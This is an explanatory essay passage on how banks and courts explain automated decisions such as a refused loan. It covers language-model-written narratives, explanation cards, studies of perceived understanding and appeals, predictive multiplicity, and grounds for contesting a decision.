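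Putting a decision into plain language also tends to make it sound more certain than it is. Suppose the bank once lent to 100 people who would have scored 2 on the network, and 20 of them defaulted. "You would not have repaid" is then wrong for four out of five such people. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop of 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers, some of whom wanted explanations to state how certain the model's prediction is. The paper also warns that a network's probabilities are often unreliable until someone has compared them with real outcomes.

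Even a change of tense can turn an explanation into a promise. "With 4,000 euros saved, you would have got the loan" states a fact about the old decision, but "you will get the loan" promises the outcome of the next one.

### Stories written by language models

A bank can automate the wording with a template, which is a fixed text with gaps for the numbers. Templates are easy to control but stiff to read, so researchers increasingly use a language model to turn the numbers into a readable account. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes this for government agencies, which could send individual refusal letters for much less than paying a person to write them. Each letter would state what evidence an appeal would need. To write it, the model would need the case record, the criteria and the findings that led to the refusal.

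*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that chooses explanation tools, runs them and words the results for a particular audience. Its three audiences are data scientists, data analysts and experts in the field where the model is used, so it leaves out people like the loan applicant.

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, distinguish descriptions, which list the inputs and their shares, from narratives, which connect them into a story. They prefer narratives because people reason and remember in stories. Their example is an applicant whom a model rates as a good credit risk. The size of the loan, 3,632 euros, has a SHAP share of +0.13, which counts towards a bad rating. The other shares are −0.12 for the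 applicant's age of 22, −0.04 for renting, and −0.03 each for wanting the loan for a car and for being female.

The description in their example is hard to use because it puts "Good Credit Risk" next to a contribution of +0.13, and most readers would conclude that the size of the loan had helped. The narrative makes clear that the loan's size counted against the applicant and that other facts outweighed it.

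But the narrative also contains things that aren't in the numbers. In it, the model "starts by looking at" the size of the loan, and renting then softens an "initial financial concern". SHAP shares don't describe a sequence of steps, and the model had no concern to soften. The narrative mentions the applicant's sex in passing, as one of the "smaller effects in the same favourable direction", so a reader could easily miss that the model used it. US credit law forbids using sex in credit decisions.

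One of the measures that Cedro and Martens propose for narratives makes the difficulty plain. It relies on perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a language model predicts the words of a text:

CSR = (PPL_shuffled − PPL_ordered) / PPL_ordered

PPL_ordered is the perplexity of the explanation as written, and PPL_shuffled is its perplexity with the sentences in random order. If shuffling raises the perplexity from 20 to 25, the score is 0.25. A high score means the order matters, as it does in a story. But SHAP averages each fact's share over every possible order of the facts, so the writer must have supplied the sequence in a high-scoring text. The score rewards readability but doesn't measure whether the story is true.

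Other checks compare the text with the numbers. Cedro and Martens cite a method by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues that tests whether the text ranks the inputs in the right order, gives each effect the right direction and quotes the right values. This catches a letter that wrongly says income counted most or gives the applicant's savings as 10,000 euros. It would miss a letter that says, "You missed a payment, which kept you from building up your savings, and an income of 30,000 euros could not make up for this." The ranking, the directions and the income are all correct, but the bank does not know whether the missed payment affected the savings.

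Even a low error rate per statement can also put mistakes in many letters. If a language model gets one statement in a hundred wrong, and mistakes are independent, a letter with ten statements has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent, chance of containing at least one mistake. A bank that sends 100,000 such letters a year would send almost 10,000 with an error. It can lower this number by having an ordinary program insert the figures and the advice, so that the language model writes only the sentences around them.

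### Explanation cards

Another problem is that readers draw conclusions that a true sentence doesn't support. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards to deal with this. A card gives the explanation and then states which conclusions hold and which don't. The provider has to work this out by running the model on many cases similar to the applicant's. Templates are enough to turn the results into text.

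The sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit records, with amounts in Deutschmarks. The bank refuses someone with no savings and advises them to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. According to the card, the advice stays valid with any larger amount, and housing and other loans make no difference. A new job or another dependant might change the decision. The advice also stops working if the person opens a checking account. Someone opening a savings account might well open a checking account on the same visit, and without the card they would have no reason to expect a problem.

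Attributions are harder to put on a card because they can be misread. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. For a patient aged 43, age has a SHAP share of −0.22, and the share is higher for older patients, so the doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient if they were older. But for some patients, raising the age lowers the predicted risk, because the shares of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, change as well.

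The card therefore adds a band to the chart. To draw it, a program takes the patient and the 50 most similar patients, varies only the age of each, and records the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the chart as showing how age affects the prediction only if the band is narrow.

A theorem makes "narrow enough" more exact. Suppose that, among similar patients, the share of each input has an average variance of at most ε once that input's value is fixed. Then a sum of separate functions, one for each input, approximates the model for those patients with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of inputs. With three inputs and a variance of 0.04, the limit is 9 × 0.04 = 0.36, so the typical error is at most 0.6 points. With 20 inputs, the limit on the typical error would be 4 points, which is too large to be useful on the scale of the loan score.

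Günther and colleagues concede that the card for SHAP is more technical than the one for counterfactuals, and hope somebody will find a simpler design. They leave it to later work to test whether either card prevents misreadings, but they cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues in which people found advice easier to understand when it gave a range instead of a single point.

### Three letters to the refused applicant

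The bank could explain the refused loan in several ways. It could send the formula:

> We refused your application because your score was 2 and we lend at 4 or more. The score is max(0, I − M) + max(0, S − 2M) − 2·max(0, S − 6), where I is your income in units of 10,000 euros (3), S is your savings in units of 1,000 euros (1), and M is the number of payments you have missed (1).

It could send a ranked list of factors:

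> We refused your application. Compared with a typical applicant, your savings and missed payments lowered your score the most, by equal amounts, followed by your income.

Or it could borrow from the explanation cards and send advice with its limits:

> We refused your application because our system gave it 2 points and we lend at 4 or more. The system used your income of 30,000 euros, your savings of 1,000 euros and your one missed payment. If any of these facts is wrong, please tell us and we will look at your application again. You would have got the loan if your savings had been between 4,000 and 8,000 euros and nothing else had changed, but we would have refused it if they had been more than 8,000 euros. You would also have got the loan if you had not missed the payment. If your income falls or you miss another payment, savings of between 4,000 and 8,000 euros may not be enough. We may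 also change the system before you apply again, so please check with us first. You cannot tell from this letter how we would decide about anyone else.

Each letter is true. To compare them, suppose a careful reader has to work out what the bank would decide if the applicant's circumstances were different:

| New case | Decision | With the formula | With the ranked list | With the plain letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
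| 5,000 euros saved | Approved (score 5) | Can calculate it | Can't tell | Approved |
| 10,000 euros saved | Refused (score 2) | Can calculate it | Would probably guess "approved" | Refused |
| 5,000 euros saved and a second missed payment | Refused (score 2) | Can calculate it | Can't tell | Can't tell, but knows not to count on the loan |
| Income of 40,000 euros | Refused (score 3) | Can calculate it | Can't tell | Can't tell |

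In theory, the formula does best, but only for people able and willing to do the sums. The Court of Justice has also ruled that a bare formula isn't an adequate explanation. The ranked list is the shortest and the closest to what American lenders send, but it answers none of the four questions and makes readers more likely to get one of them wrong.

The plain letter leaves out a good deal, including the fact that an income of 50,000 euros would have been enough. It also doesn't mention that 6,000 euros is the safest amount to aim for. At that amount, the score would be 6 and the applicant's income could drop to 10,000 euros without a refusal. These details would help some applicants but distract others.

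The sentence about having more than 8,000 euros is also bound to puzzle people, who will ask why a bank would turn someone down for saving too much. The bank may not know. The other two letters contain the same penalty or leave it out, but with either one, nobody at the bank would have to read it in plain words before signing. Writing out the limits might persuade the bank to fix the network instead.

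### Feeling that one understands

The easiest way to check a letter is to ask people whether they understand it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) did this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. In August 2026, they showed 128 people seven charts and heat maps from systems that predicted, for example, credit risk, heart attacks and faults in circuit boards. Everyone saw each picture both with and without a text that a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had written from the picture and some background on the system. Practice could have affected the comparison, so the researchers varied which version people saw first. After each picture, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

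| Rating | Picture alone | Picture with text | Estimated gain | Effect size (d_z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

The effect size d_z is the average change per person divided by the standard deviation of those changes, and a value of 0.47 is a moderate effect. Ratings of understanding rose for all seven pictures. They rose by a similar amount, 0.43, in an earlier run with 63 other people and texts by GPT-4o. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention check, but their results were almost the same as those of the full group.

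The participants were unrepresentative of the public, since 59 percent reported using explanation tools at least once a week. The texts helped participants more if they used these tools less often, so the effect might be larger for ordinary loan applicants.

It is less clear what the ratings measured, because Truss and colleagues asked no questions that could reveal whether people had understood the system correctly. Although the texts added six short paragraphs to a page, people spent only about 5 percent longer on it, a difference that could be chance, so many probably skimmed. The language model was also instructed to mention any improvements in accuracy and to present the system as a support for human decisions. Its text about the circuit board ended by reporting that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent, and the circuit board picture had the largest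 gain in rated understanding, at 0.53. Reading that a system works may reasonably increase a reader's trust in it without helping them understand how it reached a result.

Almost all of the gain in trust went along with the gain in people's sense that they understood. If they are wrong about having understood, their trust may be misplaced.

People's feeling that they understand something is a poor guide to whether they do. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write down, step by step, how the devices worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People see the parts of a device and use it without trouble, and they mistake this familiarity for knowledge of how it works. The illusion was weaker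 for facts such as the capitals of countries, probably because people notice at once when they can't recall one.

A refusal letter would probably produce the same illusion. "Your savings and your missed payment counted against you" is familiar and sounds complete. A reader may not notice what is missing until somebody asks what the decision would be with 10,000 euros saved.

In 2021, Chromik and colleagues tested whether people without technical training overestimate how well they understand a model after seeing explanations of its predictions. They gave SHAP explanations of single predictions to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 people online, and let them form their own idea of how the model worked. People became less confident in their understanding once the researchers examined it.

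### Predicting a new case

A stricter check is to ask people what the system would do in a case they haven't seen. Hase and Bansal did this in 2020 with five kinds of explanation, including LIME, for models that classified text or data in tables. People predicted the model's answers before and after they saw explanations. There was clear evidence of improvement in only a couple of conditions: LIME helped with tables, and a method that pointed to similar examples helped people predict how changing a case would affect the answer. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, so there is good reason not to rely on ratings alone.

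Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people on a model that estimated the prices of New York flats. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at predicting its estimates, but people who could see the weights were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake about an unusual flat. The researchers put this down to information overload. An applicant needs both abilities, because the bank may have made a mistake about them.

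Generated text can improve measured understanding as well as ratings. In an earlier study, Martens and colleagues gave people either SHAP values for a credit decision or a story that a language model had written from those values. The people given the story answered more comprehension questions correctly. But these questions test whether people understand the explanation, and someone could understand the ranked list for the refused loan perfectly and still be wrong about 10,000 euros.

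A bank could test its letters cheaply by giving each one to a different group of people and asking them about the four new cases in the table. Suppose 100 people read each letter, and on a given case 50 percent answer correctly with the ranked list, which is no better than guessing, and 70 percent with the plain letter. The standard error of that difference is √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 0.07, so a gap of 0.2 is very unlikely to be chance.

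The people in the test should resemble the people who get the letters. In a workshop described by Bhatt and colleagues, participants discussed a tool that screens flat rental applications. They expected brokers and experienced applicants to use its explanations to improve their next application, while already disadvantaged people would keep getting rejected. Averaging the test results over everyone could hide this difference.

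### When an explanation makes people less likely to appeal

A good explanation of a refusal might lead fewer people to challenge it. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports such a result from researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, including Marius Claudy. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. All ratings were on a seven-point scale.

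| Rating | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The release gives no standard deviations, so readers can't convert these differences into standard effect sizes. It also doesn't include the title of the paper, which is available from the publicists on request. A drop of nearly a point on a seven-point scale is substantial, but the average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of 4.

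According to the researchers, explanations worked mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. This is plausible but a little worrying, because an explanation can be respectful without containing anything useful. In 2019 Eiband and colleagues tested a meal-recommendation app on 30 people and found that empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. The sample was tiny, but the result fits the finding that a general explanation of how the AI worked did nearly as well as an explanation of the recommendation itself.

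Other experiments suggest that people value reasons whether a person or a machine gives them. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, asked 4,250 people about decisions on where to house refugees, who gets a daycare place and who gets into university. Giving reasons made both human and machine decisions seem fairer. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people consider human judges fairer than AI ones, but that the gap narrows if the AI's rulings are easier to interpret and people get a hearing.

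The decision itself may affect people's opinion of an AI system more than how it is explained. In Pfeuffer's experiment with 929 people, getting a favourable decision was the strongest predictor of whether they thought the system fair and trustworthy. If a bank surveyed all its customers about its letters, the results would therefore mostly reflect how many of them got a loan.

Whether a drop in appeals is good depends on which appeals disappear. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and reverses every mistaken refusal that someone challenges. The numbers in this table are invented:

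| Letter | Challenges to correct refusals | Challenges to mistaken refusals | All challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 500 |
| Soothing but empty | 360 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 400 |
| Informative | 180 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 260 |

Both letters reduce the number of challenges. With the informative letter, many people avoid a challenge they would have lost, and 30 more get the loan they should have had. With the soothing letter, 10 people who would have won don't challenge the decision. The total number of challenges isn't enough to tell these effects apart, and the press release on the court study doesn't mention any comparison between correct and mistaken rulings.

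A drop in appeals might also be bad in itself. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) reviews theories in which the chance to contest a ruling matters both because it corrects errors and because it respects a person's dignity. If dignity matters, a court wrongs people when it talks them out of an appeal with an empty explanation, even if they would have lost. It seems much less troubling if someone reads a true account of the ruling and decides they have no case.

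All these results come from people imagining a decision or judging one in an experiment, and someone who has lost their home or their benefits may react differently. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how an AI-assisted process affected the people whose own cases went through it.

Until such studies exist, a bank can at least check whether its letters help people notice mistakes. It could give volunteers an invented application in which the missed payment belongs to someone else, show each volunteer one of the letters, and count how many spot the error and how many would complain. If it counts only complaints and treats fewer as better, the letter that leaves the most people unaware of the error will look best.

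## Giving the person grounds to challenge the decision

Every letter the bank could send about the refused loan describes how the network reached its decision, but none shows that the decision was right. The description could be accurate even if the network used a false record or followed a pattern that doesn't fit this applicant.

An applicant who follows advice to save another 3,000 euros is using recourse, which means accepting the refusal rather than contesting it. Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes the applicant and the bank are cooperating, whereas a bank may lose trust or money if it helps people find its mistakes.

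*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines what a person has to show to get a decision reversed and concludes that attributions and counterfactuals can't show it.

### Correct by the bank's own standards

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who they are. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore distinguish three decisions about the same person, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

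- The normatively correct decision is d* = y, where y is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not.
- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p(x) is the true chance that someone with the facts x repays, and τ is the lowest chance the bank will accept.
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the bank's record of the person, which may contain errors.

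Suppose 80 of every 100 people with the applicant's recorded facts would repay, and the bank lends only when the chance of repayment is above 90 percent. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct because 80 percent is below the threshold, but it is normatively incorrect for the 80 who would repay. The bank accepted such mistakes when it chose its threshold.

"Correct" here means correct by the bank's own standards. An applicant may also think the threshold is too strict or the use of postcodes is unfair, but Freiesleben and colleagues leave these ethical objections aside. They expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation, where an applicant benefits from showing that a bank has broken its own rules.

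They rank challenges by how much the person can show:

| Level | What the person can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about whether this person would repay | Overlooked facts |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't follow from this person's true facts | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar case | A counterfactual that conflicts with common sense |
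| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar case | A LIME attribution that conflicts with common sense |

Almost every model is wrong about some similar case, so evidence for "somewhere" errors is a weak reason to reverse a particular decision.

### Refused 1,344 marks, approved for 1,382

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks, but the nearest counterfactual showed that it would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. These results conflict with the common-sense rules that nearly identical applications should get the same decision and that asking for more money shouldn't improve someone's chances.

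In 2018 Selbst and Barocas argued that explanations help people challenge decisions by revealing rules that clash with their intuitions. The applicant can challenge the tree's decision in this way. But even if nearly identical applications do deserve the same decision, the conflict between the two decisions shows only that the tree is wrong about one of the requests, which could be the one it approved.

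A made-up model shows how this can happen. Suppose each person has a number x between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank wants to lend to people at 0.5 or above. Its model estimates the chance as 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. The bank refuses someone at 0.2 and truthfully tells them that 0.26 would have been enough, although it should refuse people at 0.26 too.

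LIME has a similar problem. For someone with a 0.6 chance of repaying, its slope is −2, as if a better chance of repaying counted against people. The model wrongly estimates this person's chance at 0.8, but correctly approves them.

Common sense can also be mistaken. A lender has a good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, because the 17-year-old may not be able to sign a contract. There is less reason to trust the German tree, because it classified 68 percent of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in 70 percent.

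The conflict still gives the applicant grounds to challenge the decision. By the same common-sense rule, the bank can't defend both the refusal at 1,344 marks and the approval at 1,382, so it would have to say which one was wrong. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. The applicant probably has enough evidence for a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify a reversal.

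### Equally good models that disagree

Training a network involves arbitrary choices, such as its starting weights. Networks that are equally accurate overall can therefore give different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured this on records used to predict reoffending. The most accurate model and another whose error rate was within one percentage point of it gave different predictions for 17 percent of people. For 44 percent of people, at least one model within that margin gave a different prediction from the most accurate model.

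Freiesleben and colleagues treat the bank's network as a random draw from all the networks its training process could have produced. If the bank's record of a person is accurate, then

P(the network is wrong about this person) ≥ min(share of networks that approve, share that refuse)

Suppose the bank trains 100 networks and 35 would approve the applicant. If approval is epistemically correct, 65 networks are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 35 are. Either way, the bank's procedure had at least a 35 percent chance of producing a network that is wrong about this applicant.

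This doesn't mean there is a 35 percent chance that the refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, the network the bank used is one of the 65 that got it right. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which examines medical models, also distinguishes multiplicity, which is about whether a prediction could have been different, from whether the prediction is correct. Unanimous networks don't prove a refusal right either, since they may all make the same mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues think disagreement can justify a reversal unless the bank has good reason to prefer its own network. Their theorem seems to me to support a review better than a reversal.

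The disagreement can also be mild. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, which have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Similarly accurate models disagreed far less than in the theoretical worst case. When the models conflict, Singh and Castillo propose giving the prisoner the lowest risk that any of them assigns. A bank with the same policy would lend whenever any one of its equally good networks approved the applicant, and would probably have more defaults. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes adjusting the models until they agree, without making them less accurate. Applicants would get consistent answers, but they could no longer learn from a disagreement between models that their case was close.

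Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to draw the rival networks at random, without looking at the applicant's facts. Otherwise a bank could pick only rivals that reject the application, and an applicant's lawyer could keep searching for one that approves it.

### A missed payment that belongs to someone else

Suppose the refused applicant has never missed a payment, and the missed payment on record belongs to somebody with a similar name. Correcting the record raises h1 from 2 to 3 and h2 from 0 to 1. This brings the score to 4, the same as Ana's, so the applicant should have got the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a model is epistemically correct, and a person's true facts lead to a different decision from the recorded ones, the decision is epistemically contestable. To resist the challenge, the bank would have to question whether its own network is epistemically correct.

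Whether the applicant finds the mistake depends on what the bank sends:

| What the bank sends | Would the applicant notice the mistake? |
|---|---|
| "Compared with a well-paid applicant, your income counted most against you." | No |
| "With 3,000 euros more in savings, you would have got the loan." | No |
| "Compared with a typical applicant, your savings and missed payments counted most against you." | Perhaps |
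| "Missed payments: 1, reported by this lender on this date." | Yes |

All four statements are true of the network. An attribution helps only if it mentions the false entry, and even then it doesn't give the recorded value or its source. Huang and Grote reach the same conclusion about counterfactuals. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the error, but she might get one about something else. The bank can more easily show her the record and ask whether it is right.

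Correcting an error doesn't always change the decision. In a study by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, a representative sample of consumers checked their credit reports. Twenty percent disputed errors and got at least one report changed, but many of their credit scores stayed the same. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to run the model on a limited number of altered inputs to find out whether an error affected the decision.

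The applicant also needs to know whom to ask. *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill on the website Contestability, describes the case of an Italian woman who applied for a Deutsche Bank loan through Poste Italiane, the postal company. According to the bank, applicants learn only the outcome, which Poste tells them. In October 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined both companies, partly because neither company's privacy notice named the other as a recipient of her data. The authority did not find that the decision was automated.

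A person who proves an error may still not get it corrected. ProPublica, a news organisation, analysed US federal complaint data and found that two of the country's three big credit bureaus had sharply cut the share of complaints they resolved in the customer's favour. By October 2025, one of the two, TransUnion, was granting relief about half as often as before.

### Facts the network never considered

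Suppose the applicant did miss the payment, but only because they were in hospital, and they have since repaid two loans abroad. The toy network has no input for the hospital stay or the loans. A refusal can be epistemically correct given income, savings and missed payments, but incorrect once someone considers the other facts, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. Such evidence is usually the closest anyone can get to normative contestability, because nobody can observe in advance whether a person will repay.

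They support this with a theorem: on average, perfect models with more facts make no more normatively incorrect decisions than perfect models with fewer. The proof works for a bank that lends whenever repayment is more likely than not, but the result can fail for a stricter bank. Suppose 100 applicants each seem to have a 94 percent chance of repaying, and the bank requires more than 90 percent. It lends to all of them, and 6 default. If an extra fact shows that 50 are certain to repay and the other 50 have an 88 percent chance, the bank refuses the second group, 44 of whom would have repaid, so it makes 44 wrong decisions instead of 6.

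The bank still benefits from considering new evidence, even when doing so increases the number of mistakes, because a 90 percent threshold makes sense if one default costs as much as nine lost customers.

In practice, the bank has no model that includes hospital stays or foreign loans, so the applicant has to argue that these facts change the odds of repayment enough to justify a different decision. Freiesleben and colleagues think banks should be most willing to listen to such arguments when the model is inaccurate or the case is uncertain.

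### Challenges that counterfactuals do support

A counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to contest a rejection, even if a smaller change to some other fact would also have reversed it. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who set ethical grounds aside.

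Counterfactuals can also show a person which overlooked fact to raise. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a patient, Yaojun, but wouldn't have if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets can lead to fatigue through a lack of iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that makes him more likely to have too much iron than too little, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. To make that argument, he has to know a fair amount about nutrition and his illness.

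It can be difficult to get a counterfactual that reveals discrimination. A hiring model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing every combination of n such traits takes 2ⁿ − 1 counterfactuals, which is 7 for three traits and 1,023 for ten. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to send can leave out the ones that reveal discrimination.

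Huang and Grote want people to ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number of questions has to be limited to protect private data and the model.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a similar right to test decisions with changed inputs. Stewart also collected 168 legal cases about automated decisions. Of the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with none in 1 of 11. These figures don't show that access helped people win. Stewart coded the cases alone and expects strong selection effects. Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which probably put many of the stronger cases in the group with access.

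Access isn't always enough for a challenge to succeed. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because US law shields platforms from liability. Stewart notes that a challenge can also fail because there is nowhere to bring it, the reviewer has no clear standards, or nobody acts on a successful result.

### Owing the person a justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, objects to giving consumers technical explanations at all. Philosophers distinguish how someone arrives at a conclusion (the context of discovery) from the reasons that support it (the context of justification). A judge has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, but nobody expects them to describe the firing of their neurons or how their mind wandered during a trial. Górski thinks a bank should also give reasons of this kind, and that weights and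 attributions describe only the context of discovery.

Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because a bank can formally comply with the law by sending them without telling the customer anything useful. In earlier research that Górski cites, lawyers who saw passages highlighted by explanation tools were unsure how to interpret them. Górski also compares a credit score to expert testimony. A court may rely on an expert, but it can't justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided.

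The bank could give a good justification that has nothing to do with its decision. For example, it could write that it doesn't lend to people who have missed a payment, which sounds reasonable, but Ben missed one and got a loan. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so the bank would have to check its stated reasons against the network. Górski suggests that language models constrained by logical rules could eventually write justifications, but acknowledges that they may invent facts.

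### What a notice of refusal would contain

| View | Contents of the notice | For the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Freiesleben and colleagues | The facts used, how equally good models split, a way to test other inputs, and an invitation to send more evidence | "We recorded one missed payment. Of 100 equally good networks, 35 would have approved you. You can test other figures and send us facts we didn't consider." |
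| Huang and Grote | The record to check, several questions of the person's choice, and help from a case worker | "Please check these three facts. You can ask our system ten questions, and a case worker can help you choose them." |
| Górski | The facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and the argument that connects them | "You have missed one payment. Our records show that people in your position default more often than our lending policy allows, so we refused the loan." |

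The wording and numbers are invented. Reporting how the networks split would cost the most, since the bank would have to train many networks and check that each is fair. Case workers cost money too. Listing the recorded facts and their sources costs very little, and it would let the applicant with the wrongly recorded payment get the loan under any of the three notices. If the payment is real, Górski's notice also lets the applicant ask to see the repayment records behind the bank's claim and dispute the rule as well as the data.

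## Deciding where the explanation may stop

Suppose the refused applicant gets an accurate notice with the recorded facts, the threshold and the advice about savings. The applicant can still ask why one missed payment counts so heavily against them. If the bank answers, the applicant can ask why that is so, and continue until the bank has no answer or one of them gives up. Philosophers call such a series a regress.

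The strongest form of the worry is that a regress makes explanation impossible. On this argument, an answer can explain something only if people already understand the answer, and people come to understand things only by having them explained. Every explanation would then need another explanation, and since nobody can complete an endless series, nobody would ever understand anything.

For a decision by a neural network, the worry takes four forms:

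- **Causes.** Whatever caused the decision had causes too, and the applicant can ask about those.
- **Explainers.** A bank that uses one model to explain another now has two models to explain.
- **Evidence.** The claim that an explanation is true of the network needs evidence, and somebody has to check the evidence.
- **Wording.** The words of an explanation may need explaining.

### Asking why about the refused loan

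| The applicant asks | The bank can answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me? | Your score was 2 and we lend at 4 | The record of the decision |
| Why was my score 2? | h1 was 2, and h2 and h3 were both zero | The weights and the applicant's facts |
| Why does one missed payment cancel 10,000 euros of income? | Training settled on weights that fitted the records of past borrowers | The training data |
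| Why did past borrowers who had missed payments default more often? | Perhaps many of them had insecure jobs | Research outside the bank, if anyone has done it |
| Why do you lend at 4? | Below that, we expect to lose more on defaults than we earn in interest | A decision by the bank's managers |

After the first answer, the person can ask about the threshold or the score. The managers who chose the threshold can give their reasons for it. Explaining the score means explaining the network's weights, then the training data that produced them, and then the economic conditions behind that data, which the bank knows little about.

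The training data is often the hardest part to reach. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its training data to explaining a river's course by the motion of the water while ignoring the valley. But a supplier may withhold the data, and even a public collection can be too large for anyone to examine in full. ImageNet, which researchers have used to train many image networks, contains 14 million pictures. Sarkar calculates that one person checking the labels for eight hours a day, at 30 seconds per picture, would need more than 40 years.

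Sometimes an explanation stops because nobody knows the next answer. The bank may not know, for example, why its network penalises savings above 6,000 euros. It should then say so, because otherwise the applicant may assume that somebody has checked the rule and found it sensible.

### An answer can explain before anyone has explained it

In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, the philosopher Peter Lipton accepts that people can almost always ask another why, but denies that this does any harm. His example is the moon, which always keeps the same side towards the earth because it spins once on its axis in the time it takes to go round the earth. Someone can sensibly ask why those two periods are the same, but a person who can't answer that has still learned why we only ever see one side.

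Lipton therefore holds that an answer can help someone understand something even if the answer itself is not understood. This fits the view he favours, that most explanations work by giving information about causes, since a person can know that one thing caused another without knowing what caused the first.

"You missed a payment, and that lowered your score by 2 points" works the same way. It explains why Ana got the loan and the applicant didn't, even if nobody can say where the weights came from. Even the penalty on large savings, which nobody at the bank understands, explains why someone with 9,000 euros saved gets refused.

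Going further back through the causes can even make an explanation worse. Lipton jokes about students who explain a late essay by starting with the Big Bang. The Big Bang did help cause the lateness, but so did countless other things, and it is irrelevant to the teacher's question.

However, this reply works for questions about causes but not for questions about reasons. Lipton notes that, in one sense, a claim gives a reason to believe another only if there is also a reason to believe the first. Suppose the bank defends its rule by pointing out that people who miss payments default more often, but the records behind this are wrong. It is still true that the missed payment lowered the applicant's score, but the bank's defence of the rule fails. A bank can therefore stop listing causes quite early, but an applicant who asks whether the rule is a good one is entitled to ask what supports each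 reason.

### Checking an explainer instead of explaining it

*Resolution of the dilemma in explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Suzen, 2020) asks who will explain the explainer. A bank that uses LIME to explain a neural network's decision fits a second model to the network, then describes that second model to the applicant. The Netherlands eScience Center's blog post *Let us simplify before we try to explain* imagines engineers who have to justify their choice of explainer, build models that explain the explainers, and never finish. The post acknowledges that this scenario is exaggerated.

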